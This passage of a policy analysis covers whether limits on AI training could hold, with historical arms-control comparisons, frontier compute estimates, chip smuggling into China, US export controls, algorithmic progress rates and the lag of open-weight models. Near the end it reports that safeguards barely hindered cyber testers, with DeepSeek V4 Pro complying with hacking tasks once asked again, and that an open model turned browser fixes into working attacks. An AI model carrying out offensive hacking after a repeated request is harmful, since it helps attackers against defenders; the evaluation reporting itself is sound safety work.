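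Worsening relations might also explain this, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that the first talks stalled before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and in the same year that the two countries signed a missile treaty. Still, there are only two reversals, and the people who proposed the theory also classified the cases.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because its military purpose may be visible only in the code, and because armies and businesses will use it for almost everything. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same theory and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

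A limit on training is a narrower goal, however. MIRI's draft treaty would ban large training runs, whether military or civilian. Inspectors would therefore need to tell a large training run from other computing, which may be easier than determining what a model is for. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) similarly argues that distinguishability varies between the stages of an AI model's development, so the prospects for cooperation may vary too.

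*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places the chip clusters that train leading models between missile silos and biotechnology. The clusters are large industrial sites, but one cluster may serve commercial customers, scientists and spies, and an inspector could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. A limit on training therefore avoids some of the distinguishability problem but much less of the integration problem.

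### AI beside the historical cases

In the table below, "yes" means that a condition favoured restraint while the restrictions were in force. AI has two columns because training a leading model and copying a finished one present different problems.

| Condition | Textile machines | Nuclear weapons | Encryption | Germ weapons | CFCs | Gene-edited babies | Training leading AI | Finished AI models |
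|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Violations hard to hide | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| High cost | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
| Good substitutes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Low military or commercial value | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
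| Moral taboo | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Shared interest among the strongest states | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Banned activity easy to distinguish | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Few other uses | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |

These entries are judgements, and adding them up would be misleading. Six historical cases are too few to work out statistically which of the nine conditions matter most.

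Training a leading AI model, like enriching uranium, is expensive and depends on a few suppliers. But the finished model is easy to copy, like encryption software. Vermeer warns governments against relying heavily on controls over software or model weights.

Large data centres are hard to hide, but it is hard to tell from outside what they are doing. AI Impacts notes that a data centre training a model may look much like one updating a search engine. Uranium centrifuges scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can collect, but Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI. Training therefore rates "partly" for both visibility and distinguishability. A copied model can run on a few ordinary-looking machines, and the same model can help either a hospital or a hacker.

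Existing models and specialised systems could do some of what AGI would do, but they would not satisfy a government that wanted AGI for military superiority. AI is plainly very valuable and is already used across the economy. There is no taboo on AI comparable to the one on germ weapons, and AI Impacts doubts that scientists could create one now that so many people have built careers in the field.

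The United States and China have not agreed to limit training. They have more reason to keep dangerous finished models away from terrorists, so that entry is "partly". Unlike nuclear weapons, training therefore lacks two of the conditions that most helped restrictions hold: an agreement between the strongest states and a technology with few other uses.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if catastrophically dangerous models already existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters that could run them. AI as a whole would then look more like the last column.

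*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which grades how hard various problems are to solve by cooperation, gives AI a harsher score. It rates five conditions, including the incentive to cheat and the difficulty of enforcement, and combines them into an index. AGI and superintelligence get 3,981, about four times the score of the nuclear arms race. Each grade is worth ten times the one below, and the index is the geometric mean of the five, so lowering three of AI's grades by one step each would remove the difference. The grades are one author's own assessments.

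### The nuclear analogy

Nuclear weapons are the most popular comparison for AI. The 43 works that Hatz reviewed address four areas:

- **Early development.** Some study the first attempts to control nuclear technology, including Szilard's secrecy campaign and the Baruch Plan.
- **International security.** Others adapt ideas about deterrence and arms races. A model by Stafford and colleagues, for example, suggests that safety research can increase risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.
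- **International institutions.** Many discuss an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, though most also stress its limits.
- **Domestic safety.** A newer group looks at nuclear power regulation, under which operators have to show beforehand that their risks are acceptably low.

Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout society. AI software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead its development, and it changes faster than institutions can respond. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and no event has alarmed governments the way Hiroshima did.

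Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison has three uses that do not depend on close similarity. It supplies concepts, such as the mutual vulnerability behind MAIM. It provides warnings by showing why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered the Baruch Plan.

This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives little support to a prediction that similar controls would work on AI, because that prediction depends heavily on how similar the two cases are. Hatz's selection may also favour the analogy, because she included only works that made recommendations for AI. She also reports the researchers' warnings that there has been only one nuclear age and that nobody can rerun it with different policies.

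### Evidence that would change the inference

To count restricted technologies fairly, researchers would need to choose cases before looking at the outcomes. They could take every technology that appeared in a country's restrictive bills, treaty proposals and secrecy orders over a given period, record what people at the time expected to gain from each one, and count how many restrictions lasted ten or fifty years. Finding that most restrictions on highly profitable technologies lasted would weaken Suleyman's argument more than another hundred examples of cancelled weapons would.

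Government archives could also show why states gave up their nuclear weapons programmes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would be a stronger precedent for an AI agreement if several countries with enough money and engineers to build a bomb stopped mainly because they trusted inspections of their neighbours. It would be a weaker one if they stopped because of the expense, particularly if AGI became cheap to build.

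Vaynman and Volpe's theory would be in doubt if historians found that rivals had kept a verified limit for decades on a technology with many uses and no clear line between military and civilian ones. None of the five episodes in their dead zone produced such a limit. The most encouraging comparison for controls on AI training would be weaker if inspectors working under the Additional Protocol turned out to have missed a large enrichment plant for years.

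## Who could gather enough computing power outside the rules

A project outside the rules would need a great many chips to train its own leading model. China can get large but limited numbers of them. A few other governments and companies could also get large numbers, but only while American suppliers cooperate. Criminal groups could not get nearly enough.

### What a frontier training run takes

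The leading companies rarely disclose how much compute they use to train new models, but their data centres give some idea. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, in its data centre directory, puts SpaceX's site in Tennessee at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A training run using every chip there at 40 per cent of peak speed would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, in about two days, and 10²⁷ FLOP in about three weeks. In practice, four companies use the site, and they also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

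A smaller site could do the same work more slowly. A three-month run on H100s would need roughly the following:

| | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 32,000 | 320,000 |
| Power | 45 megawatts | 450 megawatts |
| Cost of buying the chips | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Cost of renting them | $140 million | $1.4 billion |

These costs assume that an H100 costs about $31,000 to buy or $2 an hour to rent, the rental rate the Chinese company DeepSeek assumed for similar chips in 2024. With newer chips, the same work would take fewer units and less power. A project hiding from regulators could not safely rent this much computing power from a large cloud company, so it would probably have to buy the chips.

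The final training run is only part of the cost. DeepSeek put the cost of renting chips to train its V3 model at $5.6 million, but that figure leaves out its earlier research and experiments. V3 also used only about a thirtieth of 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer needs skilled people too, though perhaps only a few hundred, the number the MIRI team considers critical at the leading companies. A government could probably assemble such a team in time, but a small secretive group would struggle to do so.

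The computing power needed to compete with the leaders is rising quickly. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### Where the chips come from

In *Global Compute and National Security*, written for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Egan (2025) argues that compute is much easier to control than algorithms or know-how because it is physical and its supply chain is narrow. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips, and factories, usually TSMC's, print the circuits on silicon with ASML's lithography machines, which project the patterns with light.

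The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made by stacking memory chips. Without it, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the supply. A packaging plant then mounts the memory beside the processor and connects them with thousands of tiny wires. A country that can make processors but not HBM can produce few first-rate AI chips.

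Registering new chips as they leave these few factories, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes, would be easier than finding older ones, which have passed through resellers, server makers and cloud companies in many countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that the world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Nvidia alone is on course to make about 23 million in 2026. While production grows this fast, a register of new chips alone would cover most of the world's compute within a year or two. But a regime that ignored old chips would leave out roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 600 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

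### China's smaller supply

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Other countries share the remaining 18 per cent. China is a distant second, but it is the only US rival with both a large stock of chips and an industry that makes them.

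Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Together they would have as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. One reason is that American controls keep the most advanced lithography machines from SMIC, which makes many of Huawei's processors. SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC.

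Memory is the tighter limit on how many chips Huawei can make. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of processor dies a year for Huawei if it gave them all its advanced capacity. But by Epoch AI's estimate, only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will contain Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half will use slower memory, and most of the rest will use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as China made in 2028 would raise that to only about 11 per cent.

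Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips and delivers almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. It also uses about four times as much electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. China has plenty of cheap electricity, so the higher consumption matters less there than in many countries.

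Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that it has only about 7 per cent of the computing power they attributed to Colossus 2. They counted the cooling units on each building in satellite images, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were probably there. They arrived at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000.

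Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2, which would reduce Horinger's share to 5.5 per cent. But another building at Horinger should open in December, and in *Huawei Horinger* Epoch AI expects it to raise the site's capacity to 104,000 H100-equivalents, or about 7 per cent of the new Colossus 2 figure.

Horinger is still big enough to pass the threshold in American bills. At 40 per cent of peak speed, its 81,000 H100-equivalents would complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks and one of 10²⁷ in about a year. Both would probably take longer in practice, because Huawei's less mature software leaves chips idle more often than Nvidia's does.

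Chinese companies have made more progress in running models on Huawei's chips than in training models on them. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). DeepSeek says this software already serves large numbers of users (凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026)). Training is harder because tens of thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly.

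The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. If those chips matched Huawei's 910C, the main chip at Horinger, the cluster could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about eleven weeks. China could therefore probably train a model near the frontier without anyone's permission, but it would have far less compute left for experiments, customers or a second attempt.

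### Other governments

Several wealthy countries could pay for a frontier training run, but they would have to import the chips. The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in arranging to do so. Egan describes a May 2025 agreement for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If these were Nvidia's B200s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, one year's imports would have about fifteen times Horinger's current capacity.

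A government could seize chips on its territory and use them for a project that its suppliers opposed. It would then lose access to new chips, and its old ones would fall behind as other countries bought better ones. But the old chips would keep working for years, so a supplier's threat to stop selling is a stronger check on a country that is still building up its stock than on one that already has a large stock. Britain, France and Japan have more researchers than the Gulf states, but they also depend on foreign chips, and on American goodwill for other reasons.

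Russia has good programmers and plenty of electricity, but no factory that can make advanced AI chips. Sanctions block most legal imports, and China has few chips to spare. Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeds its supply, as Shilov reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026). Smugglers might still bring in enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP if the government paid well. Repeating that every year at the scale of the American companies would be much harder.

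North Korea would find it harder still. Its skilled hackers have stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so money may not be the main obstacle. But its electricity is unreliable, it has little experience running large data centres, and it is under an American arms embargo. For both countries, stealing a finished model or downloading an open one would be far easier than training their own.

### Companies and criminal groups

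A private company can acquire a large amount of hardware. Megaspeed, a cloud provider founded in Singapore in 2023, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. That is more than enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If a company like this could also hire the researchers, it could in principle move to a country with no AI law and train a frontier model there.

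Its main weakness is that it needs investors and a supplier willing to sell it billions of dollars' worth of chips. Both usually have more to lose from breaking American law than from turning the company down. The United States can also require a licence for sales to the company's host country, as it did for Singapore in November 2026. Such a company could therefore build AGI outside the rules only if the American government failed to notice or chose not to act.

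Criminal and extremist groups could gather far less computing power, and would almost certainly use a model that somebody else had made. Aum Shinrikyo's entire fortune would not have bought 32,000 H100s. Dealers in China's grey market for chips have told reporters of orders for 200 or 300 at a time, and of one for 2,000. Even 2,000 H100s would take four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. They could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks, but anyone can already download models trained with more than that.

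### American export controls and their reversals

The United States has more experience than any other country of trying to limit access to AI chips. It began restricting exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2019 and added the chips themselves in October 2022. The policy has since changed direction several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced chips to China |
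| October 2023 | It tightens the rules and covers more chips |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets limits on chip exports to most of the world and controls on some model weights |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with the earlier rules |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | It allows H20 sales again, but China then restricts imports |
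| By April 2026 | It has relaxed controls on the more powerful H200 and imposed a 25 per cent tariff |
| November 2026 | It restricts remote access to chips, requires licences for five more countries and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule |

Chinese companies could not legally import the best American chips, but they could generally rent them in other countries. The Commerce Department's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), aims to close this large gap by stopping companies based in China and other embargoed countries from training advanced models this way. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Secretary judged these countries to have a "higher-than-normal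 risk" of chips being diverted.

The limit on remote access is fairly low. A guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, that many chips would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

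The rule counts linked data centres together, so a cloud company cannot evade it just by splitting a cluster between buildings. A customer might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected providers, though combining them for one large run would be hard. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until February 2027 to get a licence. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, are exempt.

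### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smugglers have moved chips to China through intermediary companies and third countries. Selling restricted American chips is legal inside China, so dealers there advertise fairly openly, and researchers can count the advertisements.

CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers stated quantities, listings averaged about 1,200 chips for complete servers and 400 for separate cards. Together the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS warned that these data were probably unreliable. Its best estimate was that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a 90 per cent range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst for the newsletter ChinaTalk extended this work into 2025 and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

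Epoch AI's central estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. Its range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips in criminal cases and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The results were about 530,000 and 700,000. Because both methods rely partly on the same press reports, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

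The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling stays hidden. Epoch AI thinks the reported cases could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent of the total. With the same evidence, the lower figure implies eight times as much smuggling as the higher one. Two cases also account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of reported diversions:

- Prosecutors accuse several employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to an intermediary that sent many of them on to China. The indictment specifically says that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025.
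- Bloomberg reported that Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had imported. The other 50,000 may not have gone to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

Customs records offer a partial check on smuggling estimates. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling through Malaysia alone. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a later and apparently higher total from the research firm SemiAnalysis of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, that would be about a million H100s, and newer chips would provide more compute for the same power.

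On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) alleges that he used false paperwork and sent shipments through third countries. An FBI official alleged that he sold the servers to the Chinese government. Prosecutors still have to prove these allegations. If the servers had the same mix of chips as those in the Supermicro case, they would hold about 17,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what a three-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs.

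Enough chips have clearly been smuggled past the controls to matter, but Epoch AI's central estimate is that they make up only about 3 per cent of the world's compute, and its highest estimate is about 7 per cent. Smuggling on this scale has helped a large country with many data centres and engineers to reduce its chip shortage. A small group could not use hundreds of thousands of chips even if it could get them.

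### Whether the controls bought time

Supporters say the controls have kept China short of compute while the United States has pulled ahead. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Egan notes that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

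Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. Smugglers get around them, and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. A large gap in chips can therefore lead to a much smaller gap between models. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, and it performed about as well.

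Other critics think the controls sped up the growth of China's chip industry, much as Britain's export ban encouraged Belgium's machine-makers. Chinese companies that could not buy from Nvidia had to help make Huawei's chips usable. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

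It is hard to know how much of this the controls caused. China set up its main state fund for semiconductors in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted AI chips. Its decision to limit H20 imports in 2025, after Washington allowed them again, suggests it would now favour its own industry even if the controls ended. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says the controls are meant to limit advanced AI rather than to hold back China's chip industry. By that standard, Huawei's growth matters only if it gives Chinese developers more compute than they would otherwise have had.

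So far, the export controls have probably reduced China's supply of computing power, even counting any extra chips they led Huawei to make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Even if the controls caused all of that output, China would still have over two million fewer H100-equivalents that year than if it could have bought the three million H200s in CFR's example, which are about as fast as H100s. The loss would be smaller if China had refused most of those chips. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a forum post, considers a sale of 700,000 to 900,000, which is close to Huawei's entire output. Compared with a sale of that size, the controls might have reduced China's supply in 2026 by almost nothing, but only if Huawei would have made no AI chips without them, which is very unlikely.

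The long-term effect depends on whether the extra Chinese production eventually exceeds the imports that China gave up. To judge that, researchers would need to know how many American chips Chinese companies would buy if both governments let them, which chips trained each leading Chinese model, and how much of China's chip investment was planned before October 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government needs something like a requirement that cloud companies identify their customers, because otherwise it cannot tell how China uses the compute it can access.

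The most useful evidence may come from Huawei's chip production in 2027, after its stockpile of foreign memory has run out. If production falls, export controls are still limiting China's supply. If it keeps growing with Chinese memory, the controls may have delayed China by only a few years.

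## How better algorithms and copied models weaken limits on chips

Chip controls limit how much computing power an outside project can use, but the amount it needs keeps falling as developers find better methods. A project that downloads or steals a finished model can skip most of the training. Chip controls will therefore stay useful for longer if algorithms improve slowly and developers guard their models well.

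### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

If one developer reaches a test score this year with 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and another reaches it next year with 10²⁴, the compute required for that score has fallen tenfold. Researchers count the whole fall as algorithmic progress, although better training data may have caused part of it. Published estimates of the yearly fall range from about threefold to sixtyfold, largely because they measure different things.

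The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted the words in two standard collections of text, and used a statistical model to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. They estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given score about every eight months, which reduces it by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a factor of between 5.3 and 1.8 a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and excludes post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions or reason through problems.

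Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, studied models released between 2023 and 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute and their scores on an index that averages ten tests. For each score level, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before, to estimate how fast the compute needed was falling. The estimates ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of sixteenfold. An average that gave more weight to levels with more models was about sixtyfold. After considering other research, Scher settled on twentyfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure was between twofold and 200-fold.

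Scher was measuring catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a score falls once somebody has reached it. Catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that the goal is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. The result also depends on how inefficient the first model was. Anson Ho gives an extreme example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If compute kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

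A critic replying to Scher's post suspected that two models that used a lot of compute, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, explained the high figure. Scher removed both, and the average fell only to 44-fold, while the median did not change. He also found that a small Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba outperformed a larger Qwen2.5 model, released seven and a half months earlier, that had used about ten times as much training compute. That is equivalent to a fortyfold fall in the compute needed over a year. Some of these gains may be less useful than they look, because newer models have had more chance to train for the tests, and reasoning models do better partly by using more compute when they run.

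Other estimates fall in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a common scale. Its main method gives about sixfold a year, and a method like Scher's gives a median of tenfold, with a range from two to 400. Ho, who led the 2024 study, now guesses tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between two and 50. One reason for doubt is that his models assumed every company's methods were equally good at any given time. Another researcher has calculated that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the models estimated because of this assumption.

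Even by the low estimates, algorithms are improving fast enough to undermine a fixed compute threshold within a few years. Epoch AI's capabilities index gives Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, a score of 148, close to the 150 it gives OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eleventh of its very uncertain figure for GPT-5. The Kimi K2.5 estimate is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and far below the 10²⁶ in the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

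### How long a compute limit lasts

How long a limit on compute lasts depends on these rates. Suppose training a dangerous model would take *C* FLOP today, and the largest run an outside project could complete is *c* FLOP. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, it will be *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. The project can build the model when this reaches *c*, so the limit holds for ln(*C*/*c*)/ln(*g*) years.

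| Gap between *C* and *c* | *g* = 1.5 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 100 times | 11 years | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 17 years | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |

The first column shows what might happen if restrictions on research slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5 times a year. Cutting *g* from 3 to 1.5 adds about seven years to the time needed to close a hundredfold gap. Finding and removing nine-tenths of an outside project's chips adds about two years if *g* is 3, but only seven months if *g* is 60. Chip controls therefore delay such a project less when algorithms improve quickly, which is why MIRI's draft treaty also restricts research.

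The same formula gives a rough idea of how long that treaty's limit on unregistered clusters would last. Sixteen H100s can perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. If a dangerous model needed 10²⁶ FLOP today and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a cluster of that size could train one within a year after about 5.7 years. If they became sixty times as efficient each year, the wait would be about 18 months. An outside project that kept adding chips would get there sooner. If it started with a hundredth of the compute it needed and algorithms improved threefold a year, doubling its compute every year would cut the wait from 4.2 years to 2.6.

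Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses the eight-month halving time to make a similar calculation. He finds that if the leaders paused, a project with a tenth of their compute could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He thinks progress would probably slow during a pause, because fewer people would work on AI and they would have less compute for experiments. But research doesn't need conspicuous buildings, and he considers the worldwide surveillance needed to rule out secret work much more frightening than tracking chips. He concludes that a large coalition could probably use chip controls to hold off the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades. He thinks the first few years would be the most valuable for safety research anyway.

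### What the formula leaves out

The formula requires a value for *C*, but nobody knows how much compute AGI will take, and developers may find out only by building it.

It also assumes that outsiders learn the best methods as soon as somebody finds them. A company may slow outsiders down by keeping its methods secret. Carlsmith points out that an international regime could help spread the methods if it approved new models one at a time. To show that its next model was safe, a country might have to reveal how the model worked to inspectors from rival states, who could pass the methods to secret projects at home.

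The right value of *g* depends on whether anyone has already built the dangerous model. Scher's high figures describe followers copying an existing model. If governments stopped development before anyone built AGI, outsiders would have no AGI to learn from, and progress would probably be closer to the slower rates at the frontier. But a project could start from downloaded weights instead of training from scratch, which would make *C* much smaller from the beginning.

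AI might also speed up the research itself. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports one possible sign of this at OpenAI, where contributors to the coding tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later. Ho doubts that automated research would cut compute requirements by a factor of 100,000 in a year, but gives it about a 15 per cent chance. At that speed, a hundredfold gap would close in less than five months.

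### Why computing power still matters

Some evidence suggests that better algorithms would help a small project much less than the commonly cited rates of progress imply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that earlier research had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed important inventions from small models one at a time and measured how much worse the models became. The inventions they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others described in published research accounted for less than another tenfold.

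Most of the missing gain came from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In experiments, a modern transformer was about six times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP of training compute and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

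A gain of less than a hundredfold over eleven years is at most about 1.5 times a year. If an outside project improved at that rate, a hundredfold gap would last at least eleven years, even without restrictions on research. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in a few minutes. When Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to 10²³ FLOP, a more realistic size for a hidden project, the rate was 2.23 times a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gap would last less than six years. They also left out post-training and did not test better data themselves. Ho thinks better data may explain most of the recent progress, and data is easy to copy.

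Finding new methods also takes compute. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to discover and test. That would slow a small project working alone, and it might also slow automated AI researchers. It would matter less if somebody else published the results.

Progress at the frontier has come from both compute and algorithms. Ho and colleagues found that larger training runs contributed even more to progress between 2012 and 2023 than better algorithms did. When DeepSeek produced a cheap reasoning model in January 2025, Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* predicted that companies with more chips would adopt its methods and build larger models. That advantage helps a leader that keeps building, as Amodei wants democracies to do. It is less helpful to a coalition that has stopped building,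 because the outside project can keep improving.

### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't monitor what people do with them or stop people from removing the safeguards. The main protection left is that the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January on its general index. That spring, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months.

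The choice of tests explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure may better reflect the lag on unfamiliar work.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that on 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how well the models would do against a well-protected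 company. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but usually complied when asked again.

These lags give defenders about half a year of what Toner calls an adaptation buffer, which they may not always be able to use well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. By October 2026, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model for hacking on Epoch AI's index, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

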